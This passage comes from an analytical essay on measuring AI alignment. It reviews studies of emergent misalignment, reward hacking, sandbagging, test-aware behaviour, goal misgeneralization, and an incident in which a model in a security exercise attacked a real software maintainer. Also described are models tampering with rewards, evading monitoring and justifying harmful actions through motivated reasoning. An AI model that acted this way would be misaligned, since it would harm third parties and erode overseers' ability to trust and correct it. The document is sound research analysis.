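Two uncorrelated tests give 1 ÷ (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2. If their correlation is 0.8, the result is 1 ÷ (0.9² + 0.1²) = 1.22, so the two tests measure only slightly more than one thing.

These statistics describe differences between systems, so they miss any fault that all the systems share. If every version of Ledger paid one in three forged invoices, the forgery test would add nothing to the variation between versions, even though the city would want to know the result.

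### Twenty-four models under pressure

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine developers in 904 scenarios where good behaviour had a downside. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours, including honesty, privacy, resistance to manipulation and power-seeking. In one scenario, a user wants help polishing the pitch for a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user mentions having raised $2 million for an earlier company. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each response from 1 to 5.

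Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the rest. More than 95 per cent of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and the average was 0.54. The first component accounted for 60.2 per cent of the variation in scores and the second for 7.8 per cent. With random scores for the same number of models and behaviours, the first component would rarely account for more than 14 per cent. Petrova and Burden compare their result to the general factor in intelligence research, where people who are good at one kind of puzzle tend to be good at others.

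Some behaviours correlated much more strongly with this general factor than others. The correlation was 0.96 for avoiding strategic deception, but only 0.37 for behaving properly when aware of being tested and 0.23 for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on these last two, so their scores varied little. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether an AI that hides its abilities would also misbehave in other ways.

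Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative correlation, at −0.113. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better-aligned models are less inclined to preserve themselves, but their scoring seems to imply the opposite. In their example, a user asks whether the model would like its kill switch removed, and the model scores a 5 for supporting the switch. A high score therefore means that the model accepts being shut down, and the negative correlation means that models with better scores on the other behaviours accepted it slightly less.

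The relationship is too weak to support either interpretation. With 24 models, a correlation between about -0.4 and 0.4 could easily be due to chance. It is safest to conclude that a model's general score is almost no help in predicting whether it would accept being shut down. Agent-4's wish to avoid shutdown helps drive the plot of AI 2027, so anyone modelling a similar scenario would need to measure acceptance of shutdown separately.

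The general factor also correlates with capability. Across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the correlation was 0.72, so capability can account for about half the variation in general alignment (0.72² ≈ 0.52). More capable models may be better at recognising what a situation calls for. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training.

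This is consistent with race games in which developers give up safety for speed, because the best-funded companies can do better on both while each still faces a trade-off between them. But a forecaster who took an alignment parameter from these scores would partly be measuring capability twice.

Even with a strong general factor, a model's scores can be uneven. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 4.66, but scored 4.88 for safety and only 4.03 for *robustness*, its ability to behave well when users try to trick it. Robustness was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models. GPT-4o scored 3.69 overall but 1.67 for protecting private data, so its overall score would badly mislead a buyer who wanted a model to handle medical records.

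### One company's models

OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker links between tests. It compared 13 of the company's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 alignment evaluations, some from inside OpenAI and others from outside researchers. The evaluations covered subjects such as deception, sycophancy, factual accuracy and *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task.

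The average correlation between evaluations was only 0.107. That is still more than chance would produce, since shuffling the scores gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029. The first component accounted for 28.2 per cent of the variation, compared with a chance range of 15.3 to 20.8 per cent. The chance range is high because there are only 13 models. They can differ along at most 12 components, so the first always accounts for at least a twelfth of the variation, and random variation usually makes that share larger.

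Tests of the same quality often gave correlated results. Two tests of sycophancy were strongly correlated, as were two tests of whether a model recognises that it lacks the information to answer, but two tests of reward hacking were not. A modeller who wanted a separate score for reward hacking would have to decide which test to rely on.

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether capability explained the pattern by removing the part of each score that mathematics, science and coding results could predict. The average correlation fell to 0.063, while the first component's share barely changed, at 28.8 per cent. They also calculated the first component without one evaluation and used it to predict the scores on that evaluation. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.288, or 0.165 after they controlled for capability. An average of the known scores therefore helps only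 a little in predicting how a model will do on a new alignment test.

### Training some parts and improving others

The same researchers then ran an experiment that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They trained two models with the same amount of computing power. One received OpenAI's standard training data, and the other received that data with 5 per cent replaced by conversations that rewarded beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm.

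The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that Jagadeesh and colleagues had not used in training, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. Another model, which received beneficial training only in conversations about health, improved on 17 of 19 evaluations in other areas. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

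Rewarding good behaviour caused the improvement. Training on the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness produced no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations checked.

Scores on different evaluations can be almost uncorrelated across models and still rise together when one cause affects them all. History and chemistry marks may be nearly unrelated among a school's pupils, but a good night's sleep before the exams would raise both. One number might therefore be enough to represent the effect of a particular training programme, even if describing the trained model takes several.

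Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore also compared only the cases where neither model refused, and the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. But its score on the test for scheming rose only from 0.549 to 0.551, and its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning fell from 0.613 to 0.610. Refusing may be the right response in a scheming test, but when the trained model went ahead with the task, it hardly did better on these two tests, which are among those that matter most to a strategist.

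### When one bad lesson spreads

Alignment can also deteriorate in many areas at once. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which is called *fine-tuning*. The examples contained computer code with security holes. The model began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, and sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

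The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's group found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

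Researchers have looked for that character inside the models. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. A *direction* is a pattern of increases and decreases across such a list, and researchers can "steer" a model by adding or subtracting that pattern while the model runs. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair. From about 2.1 million candidate directions, they picked the 1,000 that had grown most and tested each by steering.

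Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them behave better. Further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code.

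The finding is not limited to OpenAI's models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four models whose weights anyone can download. Steering with a single pattern produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. A search of a million web pages for text that activated these patterns found many stories about villains and domination.

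Nadaf found that a small group of such directions exists before any bad training. Adding them to a model that had no bad training made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, but it also prevented the model from learning the bad advice in the training data. So the experiment can't show whether the directions cause that advice to generalize or are needed to learn it at all. All of Nadaf's results come from one mid-sized model.

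*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) looked for the components responsible for misalignment in three copies of a still smaller model, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. Three of the five most influential components were the same in every copy. Restoring all five to their original behaviour reduced misaligned answers from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent in the financial copy and from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent in the sports copy. In the medical copy they fell only from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent, so much of its misalignment came from other parts of the model.

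This is the best evidence so far for a common-cause failure in alignment. If a system has a 10 per cent chance of being dishonest and a 10 per cent chance of resisting correction, the chance of both is 1 per cent when the two faults are unrelated, but 10 per cent when one internal change causes both. In the second case, a single number describes the system better, but people who catch it lying are also much more likely to find that they can't correct it.

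However, the common cause may not operate in every model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open models became consistently misaligned after training on insecure code. That result may understate how often training causes misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found that bad advice had a stronger effect than bad code, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

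Developers may also be able to weaken the connection. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained both their beneficial model and an earlier version, which had not had the reinforcement training, to give bad medical advice. On one health benchmark, the two models' scores fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35. On a general test of misalignment, the beneficial model's score fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the earlier version. The harmful training spread much less in the beneficial model, but the comparison doesn't show whether the beneficial traits were responsible, because any long period of reinforcement training might have had the same effect.

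### Eight behaviours after bad training

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that measures emergent misalignment one behaviour at a time. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets, producing 104 models, and tested each for deception, sycophancy, false statements, discrimination, abusive content, hostility to humans, dangerous advice, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They left out questions on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained to give bad medical advice would be expected to give more of it.

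For each behaviour, they measured how much of the remaining room for deterioration a model had used up. If r is the rate of bad responses before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the score is

(r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r).

For example, a model whose deception rate rises from 60 to 80 per cent scores 0.5, because 80 is halfway between 60 and 100.

The first component accounted for 77.5 per cent of the variation, the second for 9.8 and the third for 4.1. The other five accounted for the remaining 8.6 per cent. The effective dimensionality is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If the last five components have equal shares, that sum is 0.6134 and the effective dimensionality is 1.63, the figure that Domingues and colleagues report. If the eight behaviours were unrelated, the effective dimensionality would be close to 8, and shuffling the data gave 7.38.

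Before this calculation, they subtracted the average profile for each training dataset. The result of 1.63 therefore reflects how models differ after training on the same bad data, and much of that difference is probably in how strongly they react to it. A single number is a good summary of the contrast between Ministral-3-14B, which got worse on all eight behaviours and averaged 0.565, and Qwen3.8-27B, which hardly changed on any of them and averaged 0.001.

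The second component was mostly deception and the third was mostly help with weapons. The second matters for a model like Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.425 for deception but no higher than 0.066 on any other behaviour. Its average was only 0.079, so someone who saw only the average would probably consider it safe.

Part of this independence may come from the two AI models that judged the responses. Domingues and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with a person's on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement averaged about 0.6 across the eight behaviours and was lowest on weapons, at 0.30 for each judge, and on deception, at 0.44 and 0.36. If the judges consistently make the same mistakes about deception, those mistakes could look like a separate dimension of the models. The check used only about 22 responses per behaviour, so these figures are rough.

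### The same rate with different faults

Most earlier research on emergent misalignment reported one rate, usually the share of misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley's group selected. Domingues and colleagues measured this rate for all 104 fine-tuned models. It correlated at 0.84 with the average score across the eight behaviours, so it is a good indicator of how much a model has changed.

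The overall rate is a poorer guide to how a model has changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical overall rates, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The largest difference within a pair was typically 0.28, about four times what repeated measurements of the same model would produce. In 63 per cent of the pairs that differed by more than 0.20, the largest difference was in deception. Models fine-tuned on false mathematics had an average overall rate of zero but an average deception score of 0.31.

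Effective dimensionality can be low even when individual pairs of models differ greatly. The pairs include models trained on different datasets, but the calculation of 1.63 first removed each dataset's average effect. The overall rate also comes from only eight questions, so it measures the first component imperfectly. With eight behaviours to compare, a fairly small amount of leftover variation often produces one large gap. Whether such a gap matters to a government depends on the decision it has to make.

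### Why the results differ

Only Domingues and colleagues published an effective dimensionality, but the component shares from the other two studies allow an estimate.

| Systems compared | Scores per system | First component | Effective dimensionality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 models from nine developers | 37 | 60.2% | about 2.6 |
| 13 OpenAI models | 33 | 28.2% | between about 4 and 8 |
| 104 fine-tuned versions of eight models | 8 | 77.5% | 1.63 |

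The differences between these systems would produce roughly this order. Harmful fine-tuning pushes a model's behaviour in one general direction, so the fine-tuned models differ mainly in how far they moved. Similarly, a doctor who examined only flu patients would find that fever, aches and tiredness got worse together, even though many people without flu are tired and have no fever. The 1.63 is therefore a reasonable guide to what happens when training goes wrong in this way, but a weaker guide to how different companies' ordinary products compare.

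OpenAI's models are the most alike, since one company made them all and probably gave them similar safety training. That similarity can weaken correlations, just as height predicts basketball skill fairly well in the general population but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Petrova and Burden's sample was more varied. Its closed models averaged 4.05 and its open ones 3.41, and a gap like that between developers raises the correlations between all the behaviours on which the two groups differ. A modeller comparing the United States with a much less careful rival might reasonably use one number for each, but a company choosing between two of its own models would have less reason to do so.

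The size of a general factor also depends on which tests researchers choose. Suppose four of eight tests measure exactly the same thing, and the other four are unrelated to it and to one another. The first component then accounts for half the variation, although the tests measure five separate things. Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours include honesty, deception, strategic deception, resistance to deception and lying by omission, so some of their general factor may come from counting similar behaviours several times.

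The parts of alignment can be less closely linked when they cover a broader set of subjects. *Are Aligned Large Language Models Still Misaligned?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) tested models on safety, human values and cultural norms. Models that specialised in one of the three scored only 63 to 66 per cent when they had to handle all three together. Unlike OpenAI's health training, specialising in one area did not bring the others up to the same standard.

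An AI judge can also create correlations. If it favors a cautious, polite tone, it may give a model higher marks for honesty, privacy and corrigibility all at once. Petrova and Burden's judge agreed closely with people on overall scores, with a correlation of 0.84, but the listed faults it identified had an overlap of only 0.11 with those people identified, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores may have reflected a general impression. OpenAI's evaluations used more varied formats and graders, which makes a shared bias less likely but adds unrelated errors that lower correlations.

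All three studies also include too few independent models to settle whether the parts of alignment rise and fall together. Petrova and Burden tested fewer models than behaviours, and several models came from the same developer. The 104 fine-tuned models in EMERGE were made from only eight original models. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once. Adding a few unusual models could change the shares considerably.

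### Loyalty and greater capability

None of the studies measures whom a system serves. Some of Petrova and Burden's scenarios do set an operator against a user, for example by giving the model malicious standing instructions, but the scoring rules fix in advance which side is right. Two systems could have identical scores on all 37 behaviours even if only one of them would help its government seize power. In a model of rivalry between states, that difference could matter more than all the variation these studies measured.

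These tests also don't show how the parts of alignment would relate in much more capable systems. The newest model in OpenAI's comparison was GPT-5.5, and none of the AIs tested could outwit its testers. The positive relationship between capability and alignment in Petrova and Burden's sample might continue, or it might reverse once a system can gain something by resisting people.

More capable systems may also be better at recognising tests. A system that recognised every test and acted aligned during it would score well on all the behaviours, so its scores would agree however it behaved later. Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using 16 evaluations based on real user conversations. Their beneficial model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 evaluations.

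## What a partly aligned system does

Even an analyst who trusts the tests has to decide how much benefit to expect from a system with a given alignment score. A system that scores 0.9 may deliver nine-tenths of the benefit of a perfectly aligned one, nearly all of it, or none, depending on what the score measures.

### Three readings of 0.9

The 0.9 may be the chance that the system is fully aligned. If a misaligned system is worth nothing, the expected benefit is 0.9 of the full amount, although people will get either all of it or none of it. If a misaligned system would destroy nine times as much as an aligned one creates, the expected benefit is zero.

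The 0.9 may instead be the share of critical decisions in which the system acts as intended. A decision is critical if one failure ruins the whole result. If failures are independent, the chance of getting through ten such decisions is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of getting through all ten, the system would need to act as intended in about 99 per cent of critical decisions. Critch had this kind of compounding in mind when he warned against treating a value very close to 1 as 1.

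The chance that the system gets all ten decisions right also depends on how its failures are distributed. If one hidden fault makes it fail either all ten decisions or none, the chance is 90 per cent. If it always fails in one kind of situation, and every set of ten decisions includes one of that kind, the chance is zero. So a modeller who knows only that the system gets 90 per cent of decisions right can't tell whether it will get all ten right 90 per cent of the time, 35 per cent of the time or never.

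Finally, the 0.9 may be the weight that the system gives to human goals when it divides its resources, with a weight of 0.1 on a project of its own. If every extra unit of resources adds the same amount to either goal, the system spends everything on human goals, because each unit counts nine times as much when spent on them. If each doubling of resources adds the same amount, it spends 90 per cent on human goals. Most people would be happy with either outcome.

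A partly aligned system may have an incomplete model of human goals. Suppose people need ten things and the system provides only the nine its model includes. People keep 90 per cent of the value if the ten things matter equally and their benefits add up, but they keep none of it if each thing is essential, as fresh water is.

### When the goal leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an incomplete goal leads to disaster. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all keep rising, and each has a lowest possible value. A robot changes the world on the person's behalf, but its goal includes only some of the attributes. That goal is its only connection to what the person wants, and it pursues the goal as far as it can.

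The robot can settle only when every attribute missing from its goal is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its goal includes. This holds even though the goal doesn't penalize the omitted attributes.

An omitted attribute's minimum may be tolerable. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot will push the person's welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when attributes have diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough for that level.

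Suppose the city tells Ledger to save money, and Ledger does this by paying suppliers later and later. Let x be the city's savings and y its suppliers' goodwill. Both start at 0, and each unit of savings costs one unit of goodwill. If the city's welfare is

−2^(−x) − 2^(−y),

it starts at −2. Further savings can never add more than 1 to this total, but the harm from lost goodwill doubles with every unit. After five units, welfare is about −32, and after ten it is about −1,024.

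The theorem doesn't depend on how much of the list the robot's goal covers. A goal that covers nine attributes out of ten can eventually do as much damage as a goal that covers one, so a modeller can't treat the share of human values an AI has learned as the share of value it will deliver.

The early results can also be misleading. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. A system that pursues only revenue and engagement may first raise the total to 20, with all four attributes at 5, and anyone who evaluated it then would recommend keeping it. If it carries on,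 revenue and engagement reach about 7.1, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and the total drops to 14.1.

The result fails if the omitted attributes can't fall far. If the law stopped Ledger from letting goodwill drop below −2, the city's welfare would never be worse than −4.25. The result also fails if returns don't diminish. If welfare were x + y, trading goodwill for savings would leave welfare unchanged. A robot that kept every omitted attribute at its starting level would do no harm, but giving it that instruction is hard without a list of everything people care about.

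Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that welfare can keep rising if people repeatedly correct the robot's goal as it works, pointing it at whichever attributes matter most to them at that moment. For this to work, the robot must not waste resources or obstruct the corrections, and it must change the world slowly enough for people to react. If it might waste resources, the only way to be sure of avoiding a loss is to switch it off immediately. A strategist using this model would want to know how fast people can correct an AI compared with how fast it acts, which no measure of the AI's goals includes.

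### How far a little care might go

The robot in this model gives the omitted attributes a weight of exactly zero, and a small positive weight would change the result greatly. If Ledger gave goodwill 1 per cent of the total weight and savings the rest, it would stop when the city's welfare was about −10. With 10 per cent, it would stop at about −3.3. The city would still end up worse off than it started, but its loss would be limited.

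On a more optimistic view, an AI that cared only slightly about people might still leave them well off. The best argument for this is that looking after people would take a tiny share of the AI's resources. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so an AI able to collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet to its inhabitants. If it gave human welfare a millionth of its weight, and each doubling of resources were worth the same to it, it would set aside a millionth of the Sun's output for people, about 2,000 times what the Earth receives now. An AI that developers trained on human writing and rewarded for helping people also seems unlikely to give their welfare no weight at all. Even an AI that did might offer people a good deal if it could lose a fight with them, since it would lose little by leaving them the Earth to avoid one.

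The argument depends on diminishing returns. An AI that valued every extra unit of energy equally would give people nothing unless they had at least half the weight. An AI that still depended on the Earth's factories and power stations would also have to give up more to spare the planet. Similarly, people care a little about insects but still build car parks on their habitats. The AI might also value people's survival but not their freedom, and so could keep them alive in captivity, which is another case of the omitted attribute problem.

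People could also disagree about how good the outcome was. A rich and secure Earth might provide nearly all the value the future could hold if the planner's welfare function has a ceiling, as in some of Growiec and Prettner's cases, but it would provide almost none if the planner counts every additional star equally. A modeller who assigns zero to every misaligned outcome rejects the first view.

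### The right score for the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when developers specify the goal completely. Researchers first demonstrated it in simple games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used CoinRun, a game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right.

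When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent often went past it to the end of the level. It still avoided enemies as skillfully as before. The researchers counted these cases separately from capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck. Agents skipped the coin less often when they were trained on more levels with randomly placed coins.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same behaviour and a surprisingly easy remedy. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was. The remedy only works if developers know which two goals their training has failed to separate. In CoinRun they could tell, because the coin and the end of the level were both visible on the screen.

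The average score would not have revealed the problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still collected it in 59 per cent of levels. This is weak evidence of partial success, because a baseline agent managed 55.5 per cent, and an agent crossing a level often runs into the coin by accident. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

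A clumsy agent that does pursue the coin could also get it 59 per cent of the time. With more skill, it would get the coin more often, whereas the other agent would only get better at reaching the end of the level. A forecaster who gave both agents an alignment of 0.59 and expected rapid progress in capability to improve both results would be right only about the clumsy agent.

### Good behaviour that depends on the context

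Language models can also behave well in some contexts and badly in others. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's own training environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. After further training on human feedback, one model still misbehaved, but only in some contexts, a pattern they called context-dependent misalignment.

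In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and got less consistent results. They trained the models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, which the models learned about either from their instructions or from about 70,000 invented documents. Most of the models learned to cheat, but cheating did not reliably make them misaligned elsewhere.

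Misalignment, where it appeared, was concentrated in a few situations. The most misaligned model in the main document-trained group misbehaved 12.8 per cent of the time on average across six tests, but 65 per cent of the time in a test called Frame Colleague. As in EMERGE, models with nearly equal averages could have different faults. Of two that averaged about 4 per cent, one misbehaved mostly in Frame Colleague and the other mostly in a test called Monitor Disruption.

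*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a starker case. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a large model, Hacker-Opus, on 80 environments they knew were open to cheating. In simulated tests, it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to avoid monitoring, but it behaved well in tests that had no clear grader. Suppose such a model misbehaved in 80 per cent of graded tasks and never in others. Its average rate of misbehaviour would depend mostly on which tasks the tester chose. It would be 8 per cent if one task in ten had a grader and 72 per cent if nine in ten did.

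Developers may not know which contexts trigger misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, as might happen by accident in a real company. In one experiment, every recipe with fish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. After training on data in which a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions and did as well as the original model on a standard test of truthfulness. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

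The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them general questions. Even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o's answers were misaligned less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked for answers as Python code, the rate was 25 per cent. GPT-4.1's rate rose from at most 2.1 per cent to 43.3 per cent.

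If one request in a hundred used that format, GPT-4o's average rate of misaligned answers would be about 0.6 per cent. That might be acceptable for a system that answers questions from the public, but the average would be a poor guide for a system with adversaries, because anyone who discovered the format could use it every time.

Attempts to repair the models often hid the problem, but one largely worked. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Afterwards, the model showed almost no misalignment on the standard test, and only 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned with the Python format.

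Another method, *inoculation prompting*, was less successful. Developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, hoping the model won't learn it as a general habit. One set of models had learned to identify as Hitler when questions came in a certain format, and did so 31 per cent of the time. Inoculation reduced this to almost nothing in most of the models when they had no standing instruction. But giving them the instruction used in training raised it to nearly 100 per cent, and some models also identified as Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculating instruction worked much better, so the method's reliability seems to depend on details that developers can't easily predict.

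Researchers designed the training of all these models to cause problems. The results show that a model can pass a test and still be seriously misaligned in another context, but they don't show how often this happens in commercial models.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

An accident in July 2026 provides better evidence about commercial models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet. In one run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK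 AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs, so the model stayed within its limits in 79 per cent of runs.

During the exercise, Mythos 5 said that the people it was attacking were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with simulated responses in place of the internet, and separately asked it what an attack would do.

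After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it continued the attack every time, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, all except Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. Still, an alignment parameter based on a model's answers would have been far too high for most of them.

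Mythos 5's reasons were often bad. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training to complete tasks causes it, but they knew too little about the training to be sure. Motivated reasoning could also make misbehaviour harder to catch, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning will find a justification there.

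Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated security exercises to find out how common such attacks were. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
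| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because of practical barriers it had met or expected, so its score might get worse if it became more capable or the barriers were removed. A race model that assigned both systems an alignment of 1 and then made them more powerful would not capture this difference.

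Opus 5.5's zero isn't conclusive either. Anthropic's newer models suspected they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so their better behaviour may partly reflect that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so the attacks behind its 32 per cent may reflect a belief that nobody could be hurt. The researchers still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence, since Mythos 5 said much the same about people who were real.

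A small experiment from November 2026 illustrates how much this suspicion can affect a score. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7 per cent. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. Across a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, and two tasks accounted for most of the cheating. peralice calls the results very tentative, and the comparison of 34 with 7 per cent comes from a single task.

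### The same model in a different deployment

The AISI exercise ran with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. With the opposite settings, the same model could have done far less damage. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, turn this into a general argument. They write a deployed system's behaviour as

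B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model, S is everything built around it, such as instructions, memory and tools, and C is the context, including its users and the people overseeing it. A test of M alone can't determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

They illustrate this with two hospitals that use the same model. One passes each question straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. If someone asks about a drug interaction, the first system may give a dangerous answer, while the second asks for more information. Because the model is the same in both, testing it alone could not show which hospital was safer.

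Vishwarupe and colleagues then checked what 16 existing benchmarks measure. None scored whether an answer helps users check it. In the main group of 11, only one gave even partial credit for letting users control how a model reaches its answer. The researchers also collected 180 transcripts from three leading models under four sets of instructions. Instructions to help users verify the answers raised one model to the maximum score but had no measurable effect on another, so a developer can't assume that a safeguard that works with one model will work with the next.

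The audit is less damaging to strategic models than it may seem, because most of the benchmarks measure qualities such as truthfulness, obedience to instructions or popularity with users, which few strategists would use to estimate the risk of catastrophe. The audit doesn't cover tests like AISI's, in which a model acts over many steps with realistic tools. But the formula applies to those tests too, because they also use particular tools and a particular kind of oversight.

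In four earlier incidents at Anthropic, a misconfiguration connected the company's models to the real internet during security tests, although the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic later used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. Four in 9.2 million is less than one in two million. That rate reflects the mix of tasks in Anthropic's records, so it would be a poor estimate of what the same models would do if someone deliberately gave them hacking tasks and an internet connection.

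A strategist who doesn't know how people will deploy an AI could average over the possibilities and still use one number for alignment. That number would include a guess about how carefully governments and companies supervise their systems. In a race they may remove checks to save time, so the number could fall even if nobody changed the AI itself.

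## Whom the system is aligned to

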